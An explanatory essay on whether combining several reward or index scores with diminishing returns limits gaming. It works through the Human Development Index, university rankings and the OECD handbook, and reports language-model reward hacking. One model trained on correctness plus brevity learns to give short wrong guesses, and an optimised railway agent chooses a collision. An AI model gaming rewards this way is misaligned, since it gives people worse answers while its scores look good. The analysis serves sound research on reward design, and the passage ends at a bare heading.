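# Does Combining Many Reward Signals with Diminishing Returns Make Gaming Self-Limiting?

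## Combining many scores into one, and what it means to game them

A composite index is a single number made from several indicators. University rankings and the Human Development Index are examples, and the rewards developers use to train language models often have the same form. Anyone with a reason to raise such a number might game it, which means raising it without improving what it stands for. One proposed protection is a combining rule with diminishing returns, where each extra unit on an indicator adds less to the total than the one before. It is disputed whether such a rule stops the gaming or moves it to another indicator.

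Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems using the sum of two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for a response under 200 tokens (word fragments). One problem asks for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. A copy of the model trained for correctness alone worked through the arithmetic in 205 tokens and reached the right answer, 4. The copy trained on both rewards gave only a wrong answer, 1, in eight tokens. Both responses earn the same total reward, because the first is slightly too long and the second is incorrect. But the model can earn the brevity reward on every problem and the correctness reward only on those it solves.

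The U.S. News Best Colleges ranking is also a weighted sum. In the 2026 edition, according to UCLA Alumni's *UCLA's no. 2 public school ranking*, peer assessment counts for 20% of the total and student outcomes for 57%, including 21% for graduation rates and 5% for first-year retention. UCLA's peer assessment score fell from 4.4 to 4.3. Because the weights are fixed, a higher graduation rate can offset a loss like that, and the increase needed is the same whether the rate was already high or not. The total would rise by the same amount whether the rate improved through better teaching or easier exams.

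### Channels, totals and true quality

Each score that goes into the total is a channel. Correctness and brevity are channels in the experiment, and graduation and peer assessment are channels in the ranking. The aggregation rule is the function that turns the channel scores into one number. Language-model developers commonly use a fixed weighted sum, and *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such sums can steer training towards whichever channels are easier to raise, even when every channel measures something worth having. True quality is what the designer wants, and usually nobody can observe it directly. Gaming means raising a score without raising the quality it is supposed to measure.

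Gaming can happen on a single channel or on the total, and one can happen without the other. A channel is flawed if, for example, its grader accepts wrong answers in a certain format. The brevity channel in the experiment counted tokens correctly, and the problem arose when the channels were added together. Li and colleagues define hacking of a total to cover this case. A total is hacked if, for every policy (a model's way of choosing responses) that is best on the total, some other policy scores lower on the total and higher on true quality.

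On that definition, whether a policy counts as hacking depends on what people want. In the simplest version of the model that Li and colleagues analyse, no response is both right and short, a bare guess always earns the brevity reward, and an attempt at a full solution succeeds with probability ρ. If correctness is worth w_P to people and brevity w_A, a policy of guessing counts as hacking only when ρ × w_P is larger than w_A. Otherwise, guessing serves people at least as well as attempting a solution. On problems where an attempt succeeds one time in ten, guessing is hacking only if correctness is worth more than ten times as much as brevity.

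The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people start aiming at it. Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary economics, Keith Hoskin later reformulated it, and Marilyn Strathern popularised it (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*). In AI training, the problem usually appears late. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that high scores typically accompany real quality early in training, but that optimisation later carries the model into unfamiliar territory where superficial features dominate the score.

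### Reward models and the strength of optimisation

No program can check helpfulness the way it can check a remainder, so developers train a reward model as a substitute. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns from many such choices to give the preferred response a higher score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) sets out the standard assumption that the probability of people preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. The comparisons therefore determine the differences between scores but not where zero is. This is harmless when a developer uses a single reward model's scores unchanged, but a rule with diminishing returns has to flatten above some level, and the comparisons do not determine that level.

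The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Since the reward model is imperfect, the objective usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution over responses has moved from the old one, and β is the KL weight. The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

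π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here x is the prompt, y a response, π₀ the starting model and r the reward. With several channels, r is the output of the aggregation rule. The trained model takes the starting model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. If the starting model gives two responses equally often and their rewards differ by one point, the trained model gives the higher-scored one about 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1.

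Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, use the same formula, with 1/β as the agent's "optimizing power". In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a collision. The agent's score matches these values for the three safe settings but gives the collision 1.0. An agent that starts by choosing evenly achieves an average value of 0.5. Under the formula, the average falls only slightly with mild optimisation, to 0.49 at β = 1, but stronger optimisation lowers it to 0.26 at β = 0.1 and less than 0.01 at β = 0.02, where the agent chooses the collision more than 99% of the time. Cross and colleagues prove that such scores exist, but say their result leaves open how likely training is to produce one.

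### Two senses of "self-limiting"

The claim that diminishing returns make gaming self-limiting can mean two things. Gaming is locally self-limiting if the optimiser stops pushing a given channel at a finite point. It is globally self-limiting if the loss of true quality stays bounded however hard the optimiser pushes the total score. The local property can hold without the global one, but only the global one protects the people who rely on the score.

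Suppose a model divides a fixed amount of effort between accuracy and flattery. Accuracy earns one point per unit of effort, up to a cap of 10. Flattery, which the designers have mistaken for friendliness, earns ln(1 + f) points for f units of effort, so each unit earns less than the one before. True quality rises by one point for each point of accuracy and falls by a tenth of a point for each unit of flattery. A model that maximises the total score then behaves as follows.

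| Effort available | Accuracy | Flattery | Total score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 14.6 | 0 |
| 1,010 | 10 | 1,000 | 16.9 | −90 |

Both channels have diminishing returns, in the weak sense that no unit adds more to the score than an earlier one. The model stops increasing accuracy at 10 and never resumes. The total score also flattens, so anyone watching only the score would think the process was nearly over, while true quality keeps falling at a constant rate. A cap on flattery would stop this decline, but caps alone do not guarantee safety. In the railway example, the agent still chooses the collision even though no state scores above 1.0.

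On a scale with a floor, such as the railway's, every loss is trivially bounded, so it is more useful to ask how close to the floor optimisation leads. Majka and El-Mhamdi call a Goodhart effect strong when optimising the measure drives the goal to its minimum, and weak when the expected value of the goal stays below some level short of its maximum. In the benign case, the measure gradually stops being informative about the goal, but the goal still rises to its maximum. A globally self-limiting rule would have to rule out the strong effect, but it could allow the benign one, and a weak one if the shortfall was small.

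A channel can also be missing altogether. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources in which people care about several attributes and the agent's score covers only some of them. In its example of a system that recommends content, people value the plain sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The score counts only ad revenue and engagement quality.

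If no attribute can go below zero, the best allocation for people is 5 on each, for a sum of 20. An agent that maximises revenue plus engagement puts about 7.1 on each of those and nothing on the rest, for a sum of 14.1. Adding diminishing returns by taking the square root of each counted attribute doesn't change the agent's allocation, because it was already splitting its effort evenly between the two.

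The general theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell holds for any continuous score that always rises with each attribute it counts, so it covers concave scores that never go completely flat. True utility ends up below any chosen level if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and if at least one uncounted attribute has a low enough minimum. One set of sufficient conditions includes diminishing returns for people themselves, whose gains per unit of resource shrink towards zero as an attribute grows. The agent keeps increasing what people already have plenty of by reducing things they are short of.

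### The argument in four premises

The case for diminishing returns has a short statement in Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*. If a system has several objectives and the rule for combining them prevents any one from dominating, no single measure comes under too much pressure, and that should soften Goodhart's law. They add a condition, that the measures be "somewhat uncorrelated". Written out step by step, the argument goes:

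1. Diminishing returns lower the payoff from pushing any one channel further.
2. The optimiser therefore turns to the other channels.
3. Real improvement is the cheapest way to raise those other channels, or else each of them needs a separate exploit.
4. So gaming stops before it does serious damage.

Premise 4 is really the conclusion. Premises 1 and 2 concern the local property and premise 4 asserts the global one, so the step from local to global depends on premise 3 alone.

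Premise 1, that the payoff from each channel falls, is mostly arithmetic, and the slope of the aggregation rule determines whether it holds. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) use this arithmetic to argue against plain sums, which give as much credit for improving an already satisfactory reward as for improving an unacceptably low one. Their example is a pair of answers to a question about escaping from a county jail. Both have the same total for helpfulness plus harmlessness, although one recommends destroying the building with the people inside. Training experiments are needed to show whether a different slope also changes what a trained model does. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) describes one such experiment and reports less reward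 hacking after each reward was transformed.

Premise 2 is that the optimiser moves on to other channels. The relevant evidence comes from optimisation theory, from economic research on how people divide effort among tasks when only some of the results affect their pay, and from behaviour under real rankings. For example, Times Higher Education's *Metric modifications will help maintain rankings quality* (2026) announced a cap on self-citations from the 2028 edition of the World University Rankings, to protect them from manipulation. A cap is the most abrupt form of diminishing returns, because self-citations beyond it add nothing to a university's score. A university that had cited itself heavily would then have to raise its score in other ways, perhaps by doing better research or by trading citations with colleagues at other universities.

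That choice is the subject of premise 3, which makes a factual claim about how much effort honest and fake gains each take on each channel. Those amounts can't be derived from theory. They have to come from documented cases of gaming and, for AI systems, from reward-model ensembles, in which several reward models estimate the same quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest, for future work, that pooling several measures of one goal could make the combined measure more robust by reducing its variance. Averaging cancels mistakes that the measures make independently. But when several measures make the same mistake on the same output, averaging doesn't remove it, and the same exploit works on all of those measures. This risk also applies to the argument by Smith and colleagues, which requires the measures to be somewhat uncorrelated.

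Premise 4 is about how bad the outcome can get. Theorems like those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell bear on it, and so does a result by Cross and colleagues for scores that leave nothing out. They describe a restaurant agent with accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and a score that rises with each. If the score trades the two off at a different rate from the one people would choose, the agent can still get the highest score by giving up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. Such theorems show what can happen under their assumptions. Finding out how often it does happen requires experiments that track true quality during training with a measure kept out of the optimisation, because the total score rises whether the model is improving or cheating.

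## Rules that let strengths offset weaknesses, and rules that do not

Premise 1 of the argument, that each channel pays less the further someone pushes it, holds for some aggregation rules and fails for others. Many of the rules that designers of composite indices use belong to one family, the power means. For two equally weighted channels with scores a and b, the power mean of order r is

M = ((a^r + b^r) / 2)^(1/r)

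When r = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. As r approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, √(ab), and as r falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum, the lower of the two scores. Mazziotta and Pareto (2020), in *Composite Indices Construction*, classify the arithmetic mean as compensatory, the geometric mean as partly compensatory and the minimum as non-compensatory.

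Take a lopsided profile, with 0.9 on one channel and 0.1 on the other, and a balanced profile with 0.5 on both.

| Rule | r | Lopsided (0.9, 0.1) | Balanced (0.5, 0.5) | Value of a small gain on the weak channel relative to the strong one, at (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 81 |
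| Minimum | −∞ | 0.10 | 0.50 | only the weak channel counts |

The last column is the trade-off rate, the number of units on the strong channel that make up for the loss of one unit on the weak channel. This rate is the slope of M with respect to the weak channel divided by its slope with respect to the strong channel. Each slope is proportional to that channel's score raised to the power r − 1, so the rate is (0.9/0.1)^(1−r), which is 9 for the geometric mean. These rates are exact only for very small changes, but larger steps show the same pattern. Raising the weak channel from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts the geometric mean from 0.30 to 0.42, while raising the strong channel from 0.9 to 1.0 lifts it only to 0.32. Either step adds 0.05 to the arithmetic mean.

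The geometric mean still lets one channel offset another, but each further drop of the same size in one requires a larger gain in the other. If one channel of the balanced profile drops from 0.5 to 0.25, the other has to reach 1.0 to restore the old score, whereas the arithmetic mean would require only 0.75. If the first channel drops below 0.25, the other cannot restore the score, because the scale ends at 1.

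A power mean with r above 1 favours imbalance. At r = 2, the lopsided profile scores 0.64. Mazziotta and Pareto use such rules for indices of something bad, such as poverty, where a higher score means a worse result and imbalance should raise the score.

### Four formulas that "diminishing returns" can mean

People who recommend diminishing returns may have different formulas in mind. One is a concave function of the sum, such as √(a + b). Each further unit adds less than the one before, but the lopsided and balanced profiles both score 1, and the rule ranks profiles exactly as a plain sum would. The channels are perfect substitutes, so a unit of one can always replace a unit of the other. A high score on a also reduces what b can add, because the curve flattens as their sum grows. Someone who finds an easy way to inflate a has no reason under this rule to turn to b.

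A sum of concave transforms, such as ln a + ln b, flattens each channel separately before adding, which makes the channels imperfect substitutes. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024), in *A new class of composite indicators*, show that every power mean works this way, averaging transformed scores and then converting the result back to the original scale. The log-sigmoid transformation used in some language-model training is another rule of this type. How much protection such a rule gives depends on the curve. With √a + √b, a profile of 1 and 0 scores the same as a profile of 0.25 and 0.25, so success on one channel can make up for complete failure on the other. With logarithms, success on one channel cannot make up for a zero on the other, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

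Under a conjunctive rule, success on one channel is worth little or nothing without success on the other, so the channels are complements. At (0.9, 0.1), raising the 0.9 adds nothing to the minimum. A product of pass/fail scores with a pass mark of 0.4 would give the lopsided profile 0 and the balanced profile 1, with no extra credit for scoring above the pass mark.

An ordinal rule uses the order of scores and ignores their size. The best-known is the pairwise voting that Condorcet described in 1785. Here each channel acts as a voter, and each country or university is a candidate. The lopsided and balanced profiles tie with one vote each, and they would still tie if the 0.9 rose to 1 or the 0.1 fell to 0. The rule sets no rate of exchange between channels, so "substitute" and "complement" don't really fit.

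The geometric mean and the sum of logarithms always rank candidates in the same order, but the difference between them is large when training a language model. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β). At β = 1, if the reward is the geometric mean, a response that scores zero on one channel gets a factor of 1, compared with 2.7 for a response with perfect scores on both. If the reward is the sum of logarithms, the factor is the product of the two scores, so the model never gives a response that scores zero on either channel. The geometric mean also rewards a gain on one channel more when the other channel's score is high, whereas the sum of logarithms rewards it the same amount regardless of the other score.

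Designers can also set the degree of complementarity directly. *Choquet-Integral Aggregation Method to Aggregate Social Indicators to Account for Interactions* (Pinar, 2021) recommends a formula that, for two complementary channels, adds a share of each score to a share of the lower one. With shares of 25% for each channel and 50% for the lower score, the lopsided profile gets 0.30, the same as under the geometric mean. But a unit on the weak channel is worth three units on the strong one, compared with nine under the geometric mean. Two rules can therefore give a profile the same score while creating very different incentives for how to improve it.

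### The OECD's advice to index designers

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats compensation as a choice that every designer has to make. It compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with a country that scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

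Another drawback of a sum, according to the OECD, is that it assumes the trade-off between any two indicators doesn't depend on the others. This assumption often fails for ecosystems. In laboratory experiments, for instance, several acidifying pollutants together damaged plant growth far more than the sum of their separate effects.

The *Handbook* also concludes that a country would have "a greater incentive" to work on its low scores under a geometric rule than under a linear one, because raising them would improve its chances of moving up the ranking. If the first country raises one of its low scores from 1 to 2, its geometric mean goes up by 19%, while a one-point gain raises the balanced country's by only 4%.

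The conclusion is arithmetically correct, but comparing two countries is an odd way to support it, because a government choosing where to direct its effort compares its own indicators. For the first country, raising a weak indicator from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the geometric mean, while raising the strong one from 21 to 22 adds 0.025, about a sixteenth as much. Under the linear rule, each adds 0.25. The *Handbook* does not weigh these gains against the cost of improving each indicator, and it offers no evidence of how governments have responded. A false figure on a weak indicator would raise the index as much as a true one, so the geometric rule also increases the reward for faking improvement there.

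The choice of rule can change a country's rank considerably. On the Technology Achievement Index, which has eight equally weighted indicators for 23 countries, South Korea comes fifth under the linear rule and sixteenth under the geometric one. It scored 779 on patents, against Finland's 187, but only 4.8 on the Internet indicator, against Finland's 200.2. The OECD notes that countries with low scores will prefer linear aggregation. If a designer decides that economic growth cannot make up for lost social cohesion or environmental damage, the *Handbook* calls both the linear and geometric rules unsuitable and suggests Condorcet methods.

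### What a weight means

In a weighted sum, the weights set an exchange rate between units of the indicators. Suppose that an index is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a country loses one unit of x₁. The index returns to its old value if x₂ rises by w₁/w₂, and this rate has to change whenever the units do. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, therefore argue that the usual practice of giving the largest weights to the indicators considered most important is a mistake in a weighted sum.

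In their example, an index lets €100 million of GDP offset a one-point fall in the percentage of protected species, so the weight on species must be 100 million times the weight on a euro of GDP. If the designer switches to GDP per head, and €100 per head offsets the same loss, the ratio of the weights drops to 100, even though protecting species matters just as much to the designer as before. Rescaling the indicators first does not help. As a share of the leading country's figure, the compensating amount is 0.1% for total GDP and about 0.3% for GDP per head, so the two versions still need different weights.

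Munda and Nardo accept weights for a sum only if they are set by asking people directly for the exchange rates between indicators. The designer describes two countries that differ on only two indicators, then adjusts one score until people judge the countries equally good. An index with N indicators needs N − 1 such judgements. They admit that this is much harder than asking people what is important, which they think is probably why designers rarely do it. Geometric means have the same problem, because their weights set the exchange rates between percentage changes.

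Munda and Nardo say that the designer must use a Condorcet rule if weights are to express importance. For each pair of countries, the designer adds up the weights of the indicators on which the first country is ahead, plus half the weight of any ties. The final ranking is the order that agrees most with these pairwise results. In the OECD's technology data, Finland is ahead of the United States on four of the eight indicators, so each country gets 0.5, whatever the margins.

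This method has drawbacks. With three countries and three indicators, A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, each on two of the three indicators, so that no single ranking has the most support. The computation also grows quickly, since ten countries can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. An indicator with more than half the total weight decides every comparison by itself. Munda and Nardo also acknowledge that the rule ignores the size of a lead.

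They call Condorcet rules non-compensatory because a bigger lead on one indicator can never offset a deficit on another. But with three equally weighted indicators, a country that does disastrously on one still beats any rival it leads narrowly on the other two. Scoring by the minimum or setting a strict pass mark on each indicator would prevent this, so those rules offer a very different kind of protection against gaming.

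### Subtracting a penalty for imbalance

De Muro, Mazziotta and Pareto (2010), in *Composite Indices of Development and Poverty*, took another approach, keeping the average and subtracting a penalty from countries or regions with unbalanced scores. In the form that Mariani and colleagues analyse, the Mazziotta–Pareto index is

index = M − S²/M

where M is the average of a unit's scores and S² is their variance. The lopsided profile has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16. The penalty is therefore 0.32 and the index 0.18, which is also the harmonic mean. The two always coincide when there are only two channels. A balanced profile pays no penalty.

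With three channels, the index can fall when one score rises. Scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 give an index of 0.23, but raising the best score to 0.9 lowers the index to 0.18, because the penalty grows faster than the average. A country with those scores would do better to under-report its best result. Mariani and colleagues describe the index as only "weakly monotone", meaning that it cannot fall when all the scores rise by the same amount but may fall when only one does.

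The problem may not arise in practice. When the two lower scores are equal, the index starts to fall only once the best score is more than about 2.2 times as high as the others, which is unlikely on a scale where most scores are close to 100. *Measuring Well-Being Over Time* (Mazziotta and Pareto, 2018) reports that the national statistical institutes of Italy and Mexico have used an adjusted version of the index to measure well-being.

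### The dispute over the Human Development Index

The Human Development Index combines life expectancy, education and income per head. The United Nations Development Programme takes the logarithm of income, then rescales each component to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting a floor and dividing by the difference between the ceiling and the floor. It used the arithmetic mean of the three results until 2009 and switched to the geometric mean in 2010.

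UNDP's worked example for Viet Nam, which BYJU'S (2018) reproduces, has component scores of 0.870 for health, 0.503 for education and 0.478 for income. Their geometric mean is 0.593. Their arithmetic mean would have been 0.617, so the new rule lowers Viet Nam's score by about 4%.

Rodríguez (2010), then head of research at UNDP's report office, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. The old formula gave the same credit for an improvement in one component regardless of how much of it a country already had, while the new one gives countries the most credit for improving what they have least of.

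Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, agreed that the old assumption was a poor one but objected to the exchange rates that replaced it. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011), he calculated how much extra income per head would offset the loss of a year of life expectancy. This was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest figure was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents per person and cut life expectancy by a year would have raised its HDI. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) reported the opposite problem for education, where the implied value of extra schooling was many times its economic return.

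The figures for life expectancy follow from the formula. With the floors in the Viet Nam example, 20 years and $100, the value of one more year of life under the geometric mean is

y × ln(y/100) / (L − 20)

where y is income per head and L is life expectancy. Viet Nam had an income of $2,805 and a life expectancy of 75.2 years, which gives $169. The arithmetic mean would have given $309. The change of rule multiplies the old value by the income score divided by the health score, here 0.478/0.870, or 0.55. So the value of a year of life goes down wherever a country's income score is below its health score. Ravallion found that it went down in all but eight of 169 countries.

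Another reason Zimbabwe's figure is so extreme is that its income is close to the formula's floor. As income approaches that floor, the logarithm in the formula approaches zero, and so does the implied value of a year of life. The geometric mean is then most sensitive to income, so a few cents of income can outweigh a large difference in health.

Rodríguez replied that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, rather than welfare. On this view, the trade-offs are not "values" of anything and only reflect that extra income does little for people's capabilities in rich countries. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (Ravallion, 2010) argues that UNDP could hardly call the new trade-offs irrelevant, because its objection to perfect substitution was itself an objection to a set of trade-offs. It also notes that the weight on longevity itself had fallen substantially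 in poor countries, so the treatment of income could not explain everything.

Ravallion has the stronger argument about incentives. A government that wants a higher HDI score faces the index's trade-offs whatever UNDP intends them to mean, even if Rodríguez is right that nobody should read them as the monetary value of human life. The dispute is also narrower than it sounds, because Ravallion wanted diminishing returns too. He proposed an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty that averages a concave power of each component. With square roots, and the other figures unchanged, a year of life in Viet Nam would be worth about $229, between the values under the arithmetic and geometric means. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but less sensible rankings.

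Changing the mean had little effect on the rankings. Rodríguez calculated that Africa's average HDI was 62.3% of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old. Pinar found that the two formulas give most countries roughly the same score, even when their component scores differ widely. In the 2019 data that Mariani and colleagues analysed, no country in the top twenty moves by more than two places between the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. These findings are compatible with Ravallion's complaint, because a new rule can barely change the rankings and still change which improvements are most worth pursuing. Viet Nam's score fell by 4%, while the value of a year of life fell by 45%.

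Condorcet voting changes the ranking far more. In a recalculation of the 2020 HDI, published in 2024, it moved 104 of 189 countries by at least six places and left only five where they were. The Bahamas dropped 30 places because its high income could no longer make up for lower scores on health and education. Morocco rose from 121st to 94th. Singapore rose from 11th to 3rd despite its weaker education score, because it is ahead of nearly every other country on both health and income. In Singapore's case, the rule that its supporters call non-compensatory penalized a weakness less than the geometric mean did.

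### Floors, zeros and the choice of scale

An index has to put its indicators on a common scale before combining them, and the choice of scale can matter more than the choice of aggregation rule. If UNDP raised the floor for life expectancy from 20 years to 60, a year of life in Viet Nam would be worth $615 under the geometric mean instead of $169, a bigger change than switching between the arithmetic and geometric means. Raising the floor has this effect because it moves the zero point closer to the country's life expectancy, and the geometric mean is steepest near zero. The ceilings don't affect these trade-offs, because dividing a component by a constant changes every country's geometric mean in the same proportion.

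The income floor works the same way. In a country with an income of $180 per head and a life expectancy of 50, a year of life is worth 71 cents if the floor is $160 and $3.53 if it is $100. Ravallion also noted that, with different floors and ceilings, the switch to the geometric mean could have changed the value of a year of life less.

In a 2020 paper, Mazziotta and Pareto rescaled five indicators of well-being in the 20 Italian regions so that each had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Campania's scores then ranged from 75.6 for life expectancy to 98.8 for waste collection, but its arithmetic mean was 86.0 and its geometric mean 85.7. The two means differed by no more than 0.3 in any region, because all the scores were so far from zero that the logarithmic curve underlying the geometric mean was almost straight over their range.

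Suppose they had instead used another common method, setting the worst region on each indicator to 0 and the best to 1. Campania has the lowest life expectancy, 81.1 years against 83.8 in the best region, so it would score 0 on that indicator and its geometric mean would also be 0. Calabria and Sicily would have geometric means of 0 too, since each comes last on two other indicators. However much Calabria's income improved, its geometric mean would stay at 0 until it also reduced unemployment. The OECD's incentive claim would then fail for exactly the regions it is supposed to help, because a partial improvement would not raise their overall scores. The *Handbook* does require data for a geometric mean to be strictly positive. Adding a small constant to every score meets this requirement, but the size of the constant then determines how steeply the combined score rises near zero. For a sum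 of logarithms, the slope at a score of zero is 100 with a constant of 0.01 and 10,000 with a constant of 0.0001.

Penalties for imbalance also depend on the scale. Mariani and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to all of a unit's scores never increases the measure of imbalance used to calculate the penalty. In the Mazziotta–Pareto index, this addition reduces the penalty on any unbalanced unit.

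This difficulty is worse with reward models, because their zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change which response the models predict people would prefer, but it changes the lopsided profile from 0.9 and 0.1 to 10.9 and 10.1. Under the geometric mean, a small gain on the weak channel could originally offset a loss 9 times as large on the strong one. After the shift, it can offset a loss only 1.08 times as large.

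## What diminishing returns change for an optimiser

According to premises 1 and 2 of the argument, diminishing returns reduce the reward gained from pushing one channel further, and the optimiser then turns to the others. Whether it does, and how much gaming remains, depends on what the optimiser gives up by gaming. A small model illustrates this.

### Where gaming stops

Suppose that a channel's measured score m is the sum of real quality q and gaming g. The optimiser earns w·φ(m), where w is the channel's weight and φ is the transform that the aggregation rule applies to it, and pays c for each unit of gaming. Its payoff is

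w·φ(q + g) − c·g

Another small amount of gaming is worthwhile as long as it adds more to the first term than to the second. Under diminishing returns the slope φ′(m) falls as m rises, so gaming stops where

w·φ′(m) = c

If φ = ln, w = 1 and c = 0.5, gaming stops at m = 2, because the slope of ln m is 1/m, which falls to 0.5 there. Gaming is therefore locally self-limiting, as supporters of the logarithm hope. The optimiser inflates a channel with a real quality of 1.5 by 0.5, and a channel with a real quality of 0.2 by 1.8. Under a linear rule with the same w and c, every unit of gaming brings a net gain of 0.5 however many came before it, so gaming would stop only at the end of the scale.

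But the stopping point is w/c, so it rises as the cost of gaming, c, falls. It is 20 at c = 0.05 and 200 at c = 0.005. In language-model training, the KL penalty supplies part of the cost, so lowering β also raises the stopping point. Gaming has a limit at any fixed cost, but no single limit holds for all costs. Global self-limitation would require one, because a more capable optimiser is likely to find lower-cost exploits.

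Assuming a constant cost also overstates the logarithm's advantage. Tricks often run out, so further gaming costs more, and the amount of gaming is then finite even under a linear rule. If the next unit of gaming costs half the amount already done, the linear rule leads to 2 units on each of the two channels, while the logarithm leads to 1.32 units on the weak channel and 0.85 on the strong one. Diminishing returns still reduce gaming considerably in this version, but the rising cost is enough to keep it finite.

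### Why a transform can change nothing

Without the cost, the logarithm would have made no difference. An optimiser that picks the highest-scoring response picks the same one after any strictly increasing transform. If three responses score 3, 7 and 20, their logarithms are 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0, and the third is still the highest. The transform can change the choice only if the optimiser weighs the score against something else.

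Taking logarithms can change which response the optimiser prefers when the responses carry different penalties. Suppose that the response scoring 7 has no penalty and the one scoring 20 has a penalty of 2. The optimiser prefers the second on raw scores, by 18 to 7, but the first on logarithms, by 1.9 to 1.0. Risk can also change the preference. A coin flip between 1 and 20 has a higher average score than a certain 7, but a lower average logarithm.

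Diminishing returns also change how an optimiser divides effort between competing channels. Suppose it has ten units of effort, and each unit can add either two points to an easily gamed channel or one point to another channel. It puts all ten units into the easily gamed channel if the reward is a plain sum of the scores, but five into each if the reward is a sum of their logarithms. Making the exploit ten times as effective wouldn't change the even split, because multiplying a score by a constant only adds a constant to its logarithm.

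This is the most favourable case for premise 2, but it depends on the curve. With square-root returns, the optimiser puts 6.7 units into the easy channel, and 9.5 if the exploit becomes ten times as effective. So diminishing returns alone do not guarantee that effort spreads out when one channel is much easier to raise than the rest.

### The weakest channel gets the most gaming

In the first example, both channels end with the same measured score of 2, although their real qualities are 0.2 and 1.5. The optimiser concentrates its gaming on the weak channel because the first small amount there adds reward at a rate of 5 per unit, compared with 0.67 on the strong one.

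A logarithm can even cause gaming that a linear rule would not. If the weight drops to 0.4 and the cost stays at 0.5, each unit of gaming under the linear rule adds less reward than its cost, so the optimiser does not game. Under the logarithm, the weak channel has a slope of 0.4/0.2 = 2, four times the cost, so the optimiser inflates it from 0.2 to 0.8 and leaves the strong channel alone. Which rule rewards gaming more depends on the scale of the scores, since the two rules have the same slope at a score of 1. Replacing a sum with a sum of logarithms, while keeping the old weights, raises the marginal reward for gaming on every channel below 1 and lowers it on every channel above 1.

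Adding channels does not remove the problem, because the first units of gaming on each new channel earn the most reward for the effort. Consider two channels with real qualities of 1.5 and weights of a half each. Gaming is worthwhile only below a score of 1, so the optimiser does none. The designer then adds a third channel, on which the real quality is 0.2, and gives all three a weight of one third. The threshold falls to 0.67, but the new channel starts below it, so the optimiser inflates that channel's score by 0.47. The extra channel may still be worth having if it measures something important that the others miss.

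### Real effort and gaming on the same channel

So far the optimiser could only cheat. Now suppose it can also raise q by real work, which takes 0.8 units of effort per unit, while gaming still takes 0.5. Real work and gaming enter the same m, so the transform multiplies their payoffs by the same slope. Because gaming takes less effort, the optimiser cheats under every rule that rewards a higher score, and the rule affects only how far it raises the channel.

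The result is more hopeful if real improvement takes more effort as the optimiser does more of it. Suppose the first bit takes almost no effort and the effort per unit rises steadily, reaching h after h units, while gaming always takes 0.5 per unit. In a channel that starts at 0.2, the optimiser makes half a unit of real improvement and gets any further increase from gaming, which takes less effort beyond that point. If the reward is logarithmic with a weight of 1, gaming adds 1.3 units. With a weight of 0.4 it adds 0.1, and with a weight of 0.35 it adds nothing. Real improvement stays at 0.5 in all three cases. Lowering the reward reduces gaming first because the optimiser was gaming at the margin.

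The results are reversed if a few tricks take almost no effort but soon run out, while each unit of real improvement takes a constant 0.5 units of effort. The optimiser then uses the tricks first. As the payoff falls, real improvement drops from 1.3 units to 0.1 and then to zero, while gaming stays at 0.5. Both cases have the same aggregation rule and the same diminishing returns, so premise 3 must be a factual claim about which case applies to a particular ranking or reward.

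### Qualities that the score leaves out

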